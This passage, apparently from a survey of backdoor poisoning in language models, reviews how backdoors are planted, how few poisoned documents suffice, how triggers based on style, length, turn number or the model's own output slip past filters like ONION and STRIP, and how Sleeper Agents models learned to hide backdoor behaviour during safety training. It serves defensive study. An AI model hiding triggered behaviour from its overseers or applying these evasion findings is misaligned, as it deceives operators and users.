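The pre-training list also includes PSIM, the detector from the previous section, although it filters queries at inference. Fine-mixing is on the list too, although it repairs a finished model. Zhou and colleagues put Neural Attention Distillation under post-training. It also repairs a backdoored model by fine-tuning it on clean data, with a second model as a guide. The stage labels therefore separate fine-mixing from distillation, even though a defender needs much the same access for both.

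The labels also don't reliably indicate how much access a defender needs. Zhou and colleagues say that pre-training defenses assume full access to the model's training, but in their table they describe SANDE as needing only black-box knowledge. SANDE involves fine-tuning the model, which a defender who can only send queries can't do.

Some defenses fit at more than one stage. The word filter ONION can clean a training set or a user's query. The defender needs access to different data for each use, so it makes sense to record both instead of forcing ONION into one class.

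### "Sleeper Agents" and the survival of backdoors

If later training reliably removed early backdoors, a developer could worry less about pre-training data and concentrate on the last datasets the model sees.

The best-known evidence against this is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have backdoors, including one that made it insert security flaws into code when the prompt gave a particular year. They then tested whether safety training would remove the behavior.

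Backdoors often survived safety training. *Sleeper Agents* found that its code backdoors remained active after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, as *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) recounts. Backdoors lasted better in larger models and in models trained to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was the most effective safety method, especially on smaller models. Adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that bring out bad behavior and train the model against it, did worse. The model learned to hide the backdoor behavior and kept the backdoor.

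These results show that standard safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. They are weaker evidence about poisoned web pages, because Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors after pre-training, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. An attacker who can only add documents to a web crawl has much less control.

### Poisoning from the start of training

Zhang and colleagues tested that weaker attacker in October 2024. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 5% of the full OLMo dataset. In most experiments they poisoned 0.1% of the data. They then applied SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO), which aligns a model by training it directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

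Their headline result is that three of four attacks survived. One of the four, which made models favor certain products or false facts, had no trigger, so under the definition used here it wasn't a backdoor. Of the three backdoors, two survived:

- A backdoor that produced gibberish still worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts.
- A backdoor that made the model repeat its private prompt also survived. In models with more than a billion parameters, it leaked more of the prompt than a handwritten attack on clean models did.
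- A backdoor meant to switch off refusals did not survive in any measurable way. Poisoned models were not consistently less safe than clean ones.

The trigger in the third result still changed the models' behavior drastically, often making them produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn a coherent harmful response, so a more capable model might have kept the backdoor. A defender who measured only unsafe answers would call the attack a failure and might miss the incoherent text.

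### How many poisoned documents does an attacker need?

Zhang and colleagues expressed the amount of poison as a share of the data. If an attacker needed a fixed share, larger models would be safer, because they train on more data and the attacker would have to plant more documents.

Souly and colleagues, a team mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in October 2025. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing a fixed trigger string followed by gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean data and used three random seeds for each setting, training 72 models in all.

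The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data. With 250 documents, the trigger made models of every size produce gibberish, while 100 documents were not enough. At the end of training, the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 counted as a successful attack. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

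The earlier study's threshold is similar when its percentages are converted to token counts. Zhang and colleagues found that the gibberish backdoor clearly survived post-training when they poisoned 0.001% of their data, or about a million tokens, but not when they poisoned a tenth as much. Souly and colleagues succeeded with 420,000 tokens and failed with roughly 170,000. The agreement is only approximate because the documents and tests differed, but in both studies the threshold for this simple backdoor falls between 100,000 and a million tokens.

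A data-cleaning target expressed as a percentage can badly mislead a developer. If a filter leaves only 0.001% of a 260-billion-token dataset poisoned, 2.6 million poisoned tokens remain, about six times what the attack on the 13-billion-parameter model needed. Poisoned samples this rare also create the imbalance that *GradSentry* found weakens many screening methods.

The number of poisoned examples mattered most in fine-tuning too. Souly and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor that switched its answers from English to German. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed an ASR of 80%, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. A customer therefore can't rely on a large fine-tuning dataset to dilute the poison.

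The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, so their findings may not hold for larger models. Gibberish is also a simple behavior to learn, and more complex behavior may take more examples. Their main result shows how easily an attacker can inject a backdoor in pre-training. It doesn't show whether the backdoor would still be there when the model is released, because they did not put the models with the gibberish backdoor through realistic post-training.

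### What later training removes

Souly and colleagues tested persistence in smaller experiments. They put the English-to-German backdoor into Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, then continued pre-training on clean text, and ASR fell slowly. Backdoors that all started with an ASR near 100% faded at different rates depending on how the poison had been spread through training. One backdoor's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. A defender who measures ASR only once, soon after cleaning, could therefore rank two backdoors in the wrong order.

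Clean training can also make a backdoor harder to find. In one of these experiments, the poisoned model sometimes switched language on strings that only resembled the trigger. More clean pre-training quickly corrected this, but the real trigger lost its effect slowly. Such false activations help defenders who test a model with probe phrases, so a backdoor inserted early in training may be harder for them to detect than one inserted late.

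A more targeted method worked better. To imitate alignment, Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the ASR of the GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor to below 30%, and 2,000 brought Pythia's close to zero. The examples didn't contain the trigger, but they trained directly against the target behavior, which a real defender may not know.

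*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports another case in which later training deactivated a backdoor. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in an SFT dataset (2%) produced a backdoor that switched off refusals on more than 90% of triggered prompts. The backdoor stopped working after DPO on clean harmlessness data.

These experiments suggest that later training works best when it opposes the backdoor's target behavior. Safety training rewards refusals, so it tends to counter a backdoor that removes them. It does little to discourage gibberish or leaked prompts, and backdoors that produce those survived. *Sleeper Agents* is the main evidence against treating this as a rule, since its adversarial training directly opposed the bad behavior but left the backdoor in place. That study used larger models and far more malicious data than the other experiments, and nobody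 has separated the effects of those differences from the effect of the training method.

A defender can learn from a stage label that alignment came after the attack. To judge whether alignment is likely to have helped, the defender also needs to know what the backdoor does, how strongly the attacker trained it, and which alignment method the developer used.

### Attackers who plan for later stages

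In most of these experiments, the attacker made no special effort to help the backdoor survive later training, but newer work assumes an attacker who does. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) presents P-Trojan, an attack whose trigger is chosen so that clean training interferes less with the backdoor. The paper tests P-Trojan by fine-tuning the backdoored model on clean film reviews, the task the attacker poisoned, and then on code and mathematics. A defender could sensibly copy this test, because customers rarely train a model only on the task an attacker targeted.

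*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* extends the idea to software-engineering agents, which developers train with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. Its method, PersistBD, refines a backdoor after injection to make it more compatible with later training. Defenders therefore can't rely on persistence figures for ordinary poisoning to estimate the worst case.

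An attacker can also poison more than one stage. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, the attacker can poison the DPO data as well as the SFT data, by swapping the preferred and rejected answers to prompts that contain the trigger. The DPO stage, which removed the backdoor when its data was clean, is then also under attack. A survey with separate classes for SFT and alignment would have to list this attack in both. The broader classes of Zhou and colleagues avoid the overlap by putting both stages under fine-tuning, but they don't show the defender that both datasets need checking.

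## What does sorting by the form of the trigger tell a defender?

A developer who knows which datasets an attacker may have poisoned still has to know what to look for in them, which depends on the trigger. Many papers describe attacks by "trigger type", a phrase that covers two separate properties. The trigger's form is what it consists of, such as a rare word or a writing style. Its carrier is the part of the model's context that contains it, such as the user's query or a demonstration.

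### Form and carrier

The literature distinguishes roughly six forms:

| Form | Example | What changes in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Character | A look-alike letter from another alphabet | One or a few characters |
| Word | "cf" | One or a few words |
| Sentence | "I watched this 3D movie" | An extra sentence |
| Syntax | A clause beginning with "when", then the main clause | The structure of the whole sentence |
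| Style | Biblical or poetic prose | Word choice and phrasing throughout |
| Image | A pattern in a picture | Nothing in the text |

*Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) groups word and sentence triggers together as "insertion-based". This grouping is useful because a defender can in principle delete an inserted trigger and recover the original text. A syntactic or style trigger has no separate part to delete, so the defender would have to rewrite the sentence.

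*A Comprehensive Overview of Backdoor Attacks in Large Language Models* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in *IEEE Network* in 2024, instead sorts attacks by what carries the trigger. Its four classes are input-triggered, prompt-triggered, instruction-triggered and demonstration-triggered. Of the 14 works it compares, nine are in the input class, three in the prompt class and one in each of the others.

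A defender can't infer the form of a trigger from the attack's carrier. Triggers in the input class can be characters, combinations of words or writing styles. One attack in the prompt class uses a sentence as its trigger, "What is the sentiment of the following sentence?"

Two of the 14 works aren't about backdoors in the sense used here. One, in the prompt class, shows how malicious user input can make a model drop or reveal its instructions, which is prompt injection. The other, the only work in the demonstration class, alters characters in the demonstrations to cause wrong answers without a trigger. Later attacks such as ICLAttack fit that class better.

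Yang and colleagues don't discuss defenses, but a defender can use their classes to decide where to check for triggers. In the one instruction-triggered attack they list, the attacker changed a few dozen instructions in a training set and left the inputs and labels alone. A developer who screened only the inputs would find nothing wrong, whatever method they used. The carrier determines which text the defender needs access to, and the form affects whether a given method detects the trigger in that text.

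### How ONION finds a rare word

The word filter ONION shows how much form matters. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, based it on detecting words that don't belong in a sentence. It relies on perplexity, which for a text of $n$ words is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where $P$ is the probability that a language model gives each word after reading the words before it. The more surprising the words, the higher the perplexity. The filter works in four steps:

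1. A separate language model computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole input. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) uses the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters.
2. The filter deletes the $i$-th word and computes the perplexity $p_i$ of what remains.
3. It gives that word a suspicion score, which *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) writes as $f_i = p_0 - p_i$.
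4. After repeating this for every word, it removes the words whose scores exceed a threshold.

As an invented example, suppose a short review has a perplexity of 60 and inserting "cf" raises it to 200. Deleting "cf" brings the perplexity back to 60, so "cf" gets a score of 140. Deleting any other word leaves "cf" in place, so the perplexity stays near 200 and that word's score is close to zero.

A trigger word such as "cf" stands out less in a long text, because perplexity is based on an average over all the words. If "cf" adds 12 to the sum of negative log-probabilities, it multiplies the perplexity of a 20-word review by about $e^{12/20} = 1.8$, but that of a 240-word review by only $e^{12/240} = 1.05$. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) found that ONION could not defend models on IMDB, a dataset of long film reviews. ONION also gets slower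 as texts get longer, because it computes a new perplexity for each word.

### Why ONION misses sentences, syntax and style

A sentence trigger such as "I watched this 3D movie" is fluent. Deleting "3D" leaves another fluent sentence, and deleting "watched" leaves a less fluent one, so no word gets a high score. Even if the filter removed a word, the other four might still set off the backdoor.

Sources disagree on whether ONION works against sentence triggers. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* describes it as effective against insertion-based attacks, a category in which it includes inserting whole sentences, but Cheng and colleagues list it as failing against sentence triggers. The LLaMA results in the section on fine-tuning support Cheng and colleagues, since ONION barely weakened the sentence trigger there.

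Syntactic triggers were a response to defenses of this kind. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021), by a team that included several of ONION's creators, argued that inserted text made earlier attacks easy to block. Its trigger is an uncommon sentence structure: a subordinate clause, a comma, and then a subject and verb, as in "When the lights came up, the audience left." Deleting "lights" leaves this structure intact and makes the sentence less fluent, so the word gets a negative score.

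A style trigger poses the same problem. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that rewrites text in the style of the Bible or poetry, and reports that the attack has a success rate above 90% and strongly resists ONION.

Cheng and colleagues measured how different triggers change a text's perplexity. Kurita and colleagues' "cf" trigger raised it by 351, while a fixed sentence lowered it by 142 and a syntactic trigger lowered it by 167. A filter that flags increases would miss the last two. A style trigger raised perplexity by 229, but probably through many slightly unusual words, so deleting any one of them would barely lower it. These averages are only a rough guide, because several word triggers in the same comparison lowered perplexity.

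People may not be better than the filter at spotting style triggers. Cheng and colleagues discuss a study in which 180 participants rated text with style triggers as more fluent and closer to the original meaning than text with word triggers. Automatic measures gave the opposite result for meaning. On a scale where 100 means identical to the original, the style-triggered text scored 59 for similarity and the text with the word trigger "cf" scored 93. A defender can't easily use this measure because it requires the original text.

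### Thirty-five defenses compared

ONION is only one defense. Cheng and colleagues compare 35 and record which trigger forms each can handle. They divide them into four families. Sample filtering checks inputs while the model is in use. Sample conversion removes poisoned samples from a training set and retrains the model. Model purification repairs a model, and model diagnosis tests whether it has a backdoor. Counting the entries in their table gives these totals:

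| Family | Defenses | Word | Sentence | Syntax | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample filtering | 9 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Sample conversion | 10 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Model purification | 10 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Model diagnosis | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 35 | 34 | 27 | 15 | 7 |

Nearly every defense handles word triggers, but fewer than half handle syntactic triggers and only a fifth handle style triggers. A defense that handles a harder form usually handles the easier ones too. All 15 defenses that handle syntactic triggers also handle word triggers, and 14 of them handle sentence triggers, while nobody has tested the other one on sentences. Style fits this pattern less well, because two of the seven defenses that handle style triggers fail against syntactic ones.

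The families differ most on syntactic triggers, which six of the ten conversion methods handle but only two of the nine filters do. A filter examines a single query, while a conversion method can search the whole training set for poisoned samples that have similar representations inside the model, even if they share no words. One such method groups the samples by these representations, keeps the largest group and discards the outliers.

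One of the two filters for syntactic triggers looks for special tokens, such as punctuation marks, that tend to change the label. Its designers suspected that a model trained on a sentence structure partly learns the punctuation that comes with it. The other filter translates each input into a second language and back, in the hope of removing the trigger while keeping the meaning.

Defenses against the less obvious triggers are also more likely to need access to the poisoned data. According to the table, 17 of the 34 defenses that handle word triggers need at least some access, compared with 11 of 15 for syntactic triggers and 5 of 7 for style triggers. Someone who has only downloaded a finished model therefore can't use most of the defenses that might work against a syntactic trigger.

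### What the comparison can't show

Six of the gaps in the table, spread over four defenses, are there because nobody has established whether the defense works. Four are for style, one is for syntax and one is for sentences. If all six became ticks, the totals would rise to 28 for sentences, 16 for syntax and 11 for style. The order would stay the same, so missing tests don't explain why style is the hardest form to defend against.

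More seriously, a tick in the table doesn't mean a defense is effective. Cheng and colleagues also report performance figures, all for a "cf" trigger with 10% of the training data poisoned. Without a defense, ASR was 100% and clean accuracy was 92.2%. ONION has a tick for word triggers, yet it left ASR at 63.7%. Translating inputs into another language and back also has a tick, but ASR was still 78.6% and clean accuracy fell by 11 percentage points.

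A defense can also work against a trigger type it has no tick for. The only defense without a tick for word triggers, which mixes and shuffles the training samples, cut the attack success rate of the word trigger "cf" to 10.1%. The missing tick probably reflects the attacks its designers had in mind.

All the performance figures come from one rare-word trigger, so a tick under "syntax" or "style" has no matching figure for that type of trigger. Some figures also don't start from the stated baseline. For BFClass, which removes poisoned samples, the table gives a remaining ASR of 16.2% and a drop of 78.55 points, which implies a starting ASR of about 95% instead of 100%. Small differences between rows therefore mean little.

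The evidence also mostly concerns older models, especially classifiers such as BERT, and only two of the 35 rows list large language models among their targets. The 10% poisoning rate is far above the shares of poisoned data that worked in the pre-training experiments of Souly and colleagues. The difference matters most for sample conversion, the defense family that looks strongest against syntax and style triggers, because many screening methods work poorly when poisoned samples are rare.

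The survey also uses different sets of forms for attacks and defenses. It divides attacks into character, word and sentence level, with syntax and style under sentence level. The defense table lists syntax and style separately from sentences and has no column for characters. A reader worried about look-alike letters has to look elsewhere in the survey, where it suggests checking spelling before the text reaches the model.

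### Using form without knowing the trigger

Sorting triggers by form is more useful for judging a defense than for finding a trigger, because a defender rarely knows the trigger's form in advance. For example, a company that relies on ONION can see that it has little protection against triggers that use fluent sentences, unusual syntax or a change of style, and can add a second defense that covers those forms.

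The size of a trigger, from character to sentence, is only a rough guide to whether a defense will detect it. ONION finds a word only if deleting it makes the text much more probable. It can therefore detect "cf" but not an ordinary word in a suitable place, although both are word triggers.

Yang and colleagues describe one attack that needs two words to be present and a variant that needs only one of the two. A table with one column for word triggers would group these attacks together, but they differ for a defender. A query filter can stop the first by removing either word, but must remove every trigger word to stop the second. The first is harder to find when scanning a model for an unknown trigger, because there are far more possible pairs of words than single words.

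### Triggers in ordinary queries

Recent attacks show the limits of these classes more clearly, because many of their triggers have no distinctive wording. Some triggers occur in text that users would write anyway.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes triggers made of technical terms that naturally appear together in questions about a particular subject. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) uses common grammatical errors to manipulate a document search model. He, Jiang and colleagues, in *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!*, argue that people can easily spot a fixed, unusual trigger word. Imu, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, describe the attack by He, Jiang and colleagues as responding instead to conditions that a user sets for the answer, such as its length or language.

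A perplexity filter gets little signal in these cases, and a stricter one would delete or block ordinary text from honest users. Correcting the grammar of every query might disable a trigger made of grammatical errors, but the operator would first have to suspect that kind of trigger. The paper on search models assumes that the victim doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect.

Innocent users can set off such backdoors by accident, so an operator who blocked the account behind a triggering query might punish a victim.

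### Length and position as triggers

Other triggers aren't part of the wording. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger. Developers give language models information about each word's position so that the models can account for word order. A model can learn to link a target behavior to that information, and the backdoor then activates when the input reaches a certain length.

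To check that wording played no part, Wen and colleagues took short inputs and changed only their position information to stretch the apparent distance between words. With normal positions, the model gave the target answer 24.2% of the time, which matches how often that answer was correct. When they tripled the distances, the rate rose to 100%.

They then ran ONION on inputs with an average length of 100 tokens, using three thresholds:

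| Average length after ONION (tokens) | ASR after ONION |
|---|---|
| 98.4 | 98.9% |
| 95.8 | 95.8% |
| 89.9 | 90.5% |

The attack success rate fell a little as the filter became stricter because ONION's deletions made some inputs too short to activate the backdoor, not because it had found a trigger. Removing a tenth of every input would also make the model less useful to ordinary users.

STRIP, another defense, succeeded by a similar accident. It mixes each input with several unrelated texts and measures how much the model's first word varies, using entropy. Clean inputs should give varied answers, while a trigger should keep producing the same one. In this case the trigger was a length of at least 90 tokens, and each added text was about 60 tokens long. STRIP therefore pushed inputs of 65 to 70 tokens past the threshold, and their entropy fell to 0.01, compared with 0.79 for a clean model.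 For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the two models had almost the same entropy, at 1.04 and 0.98. A defender who tested STRIP only on medium-length inputs would think it worked well.

BAIT, a scanner that searches a model for suspicious outputs, did not detect the length backdoors either.

The number of turns in a conversation can also act as a trigger. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026), the backdoor activates at a turn the attacker has chosen, whatever the user writes. A filter that checks each message for odd words cannot find it, because the same message would be harmless one turn earlier.

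Neither of these attacks fits any of the six forms. A survey could add a class for structural triggers, but it would have to specify which structure, because shortening a text may disable a length trigger but would do nothing about a turn trigger.

An attacker can also combine structure with wording. Wen and colleagues built a backdoor that activates only when the input is long and contains "cf". ONION might work against it, since removing "cf" leaves the trigger incomplete. A defender who scans the model with short test phrases would probably miss the backdoor, even if "cf" were among them.

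### Triggers in the model's own answers

In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is an ordinary word, "dormant", but the model's own output carries it. A harmless question leads the model to use the word in its answer, which becomes part of the conversation. When a harmful request follows, the backdoor switches off the model's refusal, even though the user's messages never contain the trigger.

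By form this is a word trigger, the easiest kind to handle in the comparison of 35 defenses. In practice, it got past the filters. Zhang and colleagues tested four models, each with three amounts of poisoned data. The table shows the range of ASR across these 12 settings:

| Defense | Lowest ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 100% |
| ONION | 84.2% | 100% |
| Translating the text and back | 71.0% | 100% |
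| RAP | 81.6% | 100% |

RAP adds a small disturbance to an input and checks whether the model's confidence falls, as it should for a clean input but not for a triggered one.

These rates count only conversations in which the model produced the word. In the main tests without a defense, it did so in 22% to 65% of cases, though questions written to draw out the word raised this to nearly 100%. The attack also fails if the system doesn't show the model its earlier answers. The experiments covered only two-turn conversations.

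A text filter struggles here for two reasons. If it checks only what users write, it misses the word, which appears in the model's earlier answers. If the operator also runs it on those answers, "dormant" fits naturally into a sentence about volcanoes or bank accounts, so deleting it should not lower the perplexity much. The operator would have to solve both problems, the first caused by the trigger's carrier and the second by its form. The four classes of Yang and colleagues leave out the model's own answers, so a defender who used the classes as a checklist would overlook this carrier.

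The backdoor left a trace inside the model. In Llama-2-7B, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conversations that differed by one word in the earlier answer. The word "Dormant" weakened the model's internal refusal signal in 95 of 100 pairs, and the average fell from 71.0 to 67.9. A defender monitoring the model's activations might detect the backdoor when a text filter can't, although a shift this small could be hard to recognize in a single conversation.

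### Testing a wider range of triggers

Researchers still test defenses mainly on older forms of trigger. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (November 2026) tests its defense against rare words, a fixed phrase and the sentence structure from *Hidden Killer*. It poisons 10% of the samples outside the target class. Good results on these three attacks would not show whether a defense can stop a trigger based on length, turn number or the model's own answers.

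Wen and colleagues stress that length triggers are not impossible to detect. A defender who considers the possibility can send the model the same request worded at different lengths and look for a sudden change in behavior. The defender doesn't have to find the exact length, because inputs slightly shorter or longer than the trigger length also sometimes activated the backdoor.

The same approach could work for other triggers of this kind. An operator could repeat a request at different turns of a conversation, or with and without the model's earlier answers. These tests take more work than a filter because the operator has to send each request many times. But they only require sending inputs and reading outputs, so even a customer with no access to the weights or training data could run them.

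## What does sorting by the attacker's goal tell a defender?

A test that repeats a request and looks for a sudden change works only if the defender would recognize the new behavior as wrong. This is easy when the model answers a request it should refuse, and hard when it describes a company a little unfairly. A classification by goal might help, but "goal" can mean three different things:

- the security property that the attack violates, such as privacy
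- the target behavior, such as a wrong label or insecure code
- a quality the attacker wants the attack to have, such as stealth.

Every attack has a goal in each sense. The table gives them for four backdoors from earlier sections.

| Backdoor | Security property | Target behavior | Quality the researchers studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" in film reviews | Integrity | Wrong label | Surviving the victim's training |
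| 250 poisoned documents | Availability | Gibberish | Needing little poisoned data |
| Prompt leak planted in pre-training | Privacy | Repeating a private prompt | Surviving post-training |
| "Dormant" in the model's own answer | Misuse | Refusal removed | Getting past text filters |

### Security properties

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, starts from the three properties that computer security traditionally protects. An integrity violation makes a system produce the output an attacker wants instead of doing its job. An availability breakdown denies other people timely and consistent use of the system. A privacy compromise gives the attacker restricted information, such as training data, weights or documents the model can read. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around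 limits the owner has placed on the model's output.

Vassilev and colleagues put backdoor poisoning of predictive models, such as image classifiers, under integrity, because the attacker wants the model to output a wrong class. In language models, the same technique can serve different goals. An attacker can plant a phrase that switches off refusals, which enables misuse, or a phrase that spoils summaries, which violates integrity, so Vassilev and colleagues list some kinds of attack several times. A single behavior can also be hard to place, because gibberish arguably violates both integrity and availability.

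Knowing which security property an attack violates doesn't help a defender much in finding a backdoor. The taxonomy divides attacks on generative AI by goal but groups the countermeasures by attack method: supply-chain attacks, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection. This is true even of attacks on availability. Ordinary performance metrics usually reveal poisoning that makes a model much worse, but they would look normal if a backdoor made the model produce gibberish only when triggered.

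Knowing which security property an attack targets is more useful for limiting damage. Vassilev and colleagues suggest treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application on the assumption that an attacker may control its output. An operator worried about privacy can block the model's access to confidential files, and one worried about integrity can require a person to approve payments. The operator can do this without knowing the trigger, or even whether there is a backdoor. These restrictions do little against slanted opinions, which cause harm when someone reads them.

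### Qualities the attacker wants

Cheng and colleagues use "objectives" mainly for qualities of the attack. They list four:

- Effectiveness: the trigger produces the target behavior, and the model still works on clean inputs.
- Stealthiness: poisoned text stays fluent, keeps its meaning and evades defenses.
- Validity: poisoned samples remain similar to the clean ones.
- Universality: the backdoor survives the victim's fine-tuning, full or parameter-efficient, on a variety of tasks.

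They then match the four objectives to the four classes described in the section on pipeline stages. Attacks on pre-trained models that the victim will fine-tune (APMF) emphasize universality, and attacks on final models (AFMT) emphasize effectiveness, specificity and stealthiness. The other two classes match the objectives only loosely. Attacks involving PEFT (APMP) aim at efficient injection, which isn't one of the four objectives. Attacks on large language models (ALLM) aim "to reveal backdoor threats in various scenarios", which is a researcher's goal rather than an attacker's.

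AFMT uses the attacker's objectives as subheadings and puts very different target behaviors under the same objective. The effectiveness group includes both rare-word attacks that flip a label and "model spinning", which gives generated text a sentiment the attacker has chosen while keeping it appropriate to the context. A defender can find flipped labels by checking answers against correct ones, but a spun summary may have no correct answer to compare it with. AFMT divides the stealthiness and validity group largely by how the attacker disguises the poisoned text, for example with synonyms or a change of style, so in practice that group sorts attacks by trigger form.

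These groups also overlap, because nearly every attacker wants both effectiveness and stealth. Cheng and colleagues conclude that attackers are looking for a method that meets all the objectives. A defender can still learn from the labels. For instance, "universality" is a warning not to count on fine-tuning to remove the backdoor. But the label describes what the attack's designers were aiming for, so the defender has to look at the experiments to see whether they achieved it.

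### Who sets off the backdoor

*ConfGuard* (August 2025) distinguishes triggers that the attacker supplies from triggers that an unsuspecting user types. This distinction also affects who has a reason to look for the backdoor and what they can inspect.

When the attacker supplies the trigger, it is usually a rare string that nobody else would type. The victim is the model's provider, whose reputation may suffer or whose AI agent may run a malicious command. The provider can use most kinds of defense because it has the weights and the full output probabilities, but it can't rely on complaints from ordinary users, who will never see the bad behavior.

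When a user supplies the trigger, such as a politician's name, that user is the victim. In one scenario in the paper, the provider is the attacker, so no one else can screen the training data or repair the weights. The user can see the answer, and sometimes the probability of each word, but could easily mistake a hostile answer about a politician for the model's normal output.

An attacker can make the behavior even harder to notice. Cheng and colleagues describe an attack on coding models that varies its malicious code based on the user's skill, presumably so that the users best able to spot a flaw are less likely to see one.

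Some triggers belong to neither class. The code backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* responds to the year given in the prompt. If the operator's software adds the date automatically, neither the attacker nor the user has to do anything to activate the backdoor. An operator using this division as a checklist should add a third class for triggers that the software supplies.

### Defenses that depend on the target behavior

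The four defenses below look for signs of the target behavior, whereas many others search for the trigger. Each of the four works only if the target behavior has certain features.

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) requires the defender to describe the unwanted behavior. The paper compared the internal representations of triggered and untriggered inputs in several backdoored models, and found that different triggers shifted the representations in a fairly uniform direction. The defender can therefore look for a shift that causes the unwanted behavior and doesn't need to find the trigger.

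The method alternates between two steps. In the first, the defender takes harmful requests $x_i$, each paired with a safe answer $s_i$ and an unwanted answer $h_i$. The unwanted answer can be as short as the word "Sure". The defender then finds one disturbance $\delta$, added to the representation at a chosen layer, that pushes the model toward the unwanted answers and away from the safe ones:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(f(x_i;\theta,\delta),\,h_i\big) - L\big(f(x_i;\theta,\delta),\,s_i\big)\Big]$$

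In the second step, the defender trains the weights to give safe answers despite the disturbance. Ordinary questions $p_j$ with good answers $q_j$ keep the model useful:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(f(x_i;\theta,\delta^*),\,s_i\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}L\big(f(p_j;\theta),\,q_j\big)\right]$$

Zeng and colleagues tested eight backdoors in 2024. Seven switched off refusals, with triggers ranging from two tokens to a long paragraph, and the eighth reproduced the insecure-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. The attack success rate fell from over 95% to under 1% for backdoors planted by poisoning human feedback, and from 47% to 0% for the code backdoor.

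Refusals suit this method well, because any developer of a chat model can write requests it should refuse. The code result is less convincing, because Zeng and colleagues defended that model with 5% of the dataset they had used to build the backdoor. A real defender would rarely have such closely matched examples.

**ConfGuard** works only when the attacker's target output has fixed wording. It monitors the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) as the model writes, and raises an alarm when more than 10 tokens in a row have probabilities above 0.99. An ordinary answer usually reaches a point where several continuations are plausible, which resets the count, but a backdoored model may produce a memorized sentence without reaching one.

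The explanation in *ConfGuard* is repetition. If an attacker poisons a share $\lambda$ of a dataset $D$ and trains for $E$ passes, the model sees the target sentence

$$F_p = |D| \times E \times \lambda$$

times. With 10,000 examples, three passes and 10% poisoning, that is 3,000 times, compared with three for each clean answer. The paper cites earlier work in which 359 repetitions were enough to make a model very likely to reproduce a text. At 1% poisoning, the formula gives only 300, and the paper does report that detection gets worse when there is less poison.

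The tests covered three models, three datasets and five attacks, whose triggers were rare words, a sentence structure, and the styles of the Bible, Shakespeare and poetry. On Llama-3.1-8B, ConfGuard caught an average of 97% to 99% of successful attacks, depending on the dataset, with false alarms on 2% to 8% of clean inputs. It barely increased response time. Its performance hardly depended on the form of the trigger, whereas ONION's did, and ONION caught an average of between 4% and 20%. With Qwen, ConfGuard's false alarms averaged 19% on one question-answering dataset and reached 60% in the worst setting.

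Every target in these tests was a fixed string, such as a link or a command. The paper also proposes ConfGuard for propaganda that users trigger by accident, but the argument from repetition doesn't apply there. If each poisoned example contains a differently worded attack on the same politician, the model trains on each answer only three times, the same as a clean one. It has no single sentence to memorize, so its output probably contains no long run of near-certain words for ConfGuard to detect.

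CleanGen compares the suspect model with a reference model that the defender believes is clean. When the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the reference model does, CleanGen replaces it with the reference model's choice. The defender doesn't have to describe the target behavior, but the reference model must not share it. The two models must also split text into tokens the same way.

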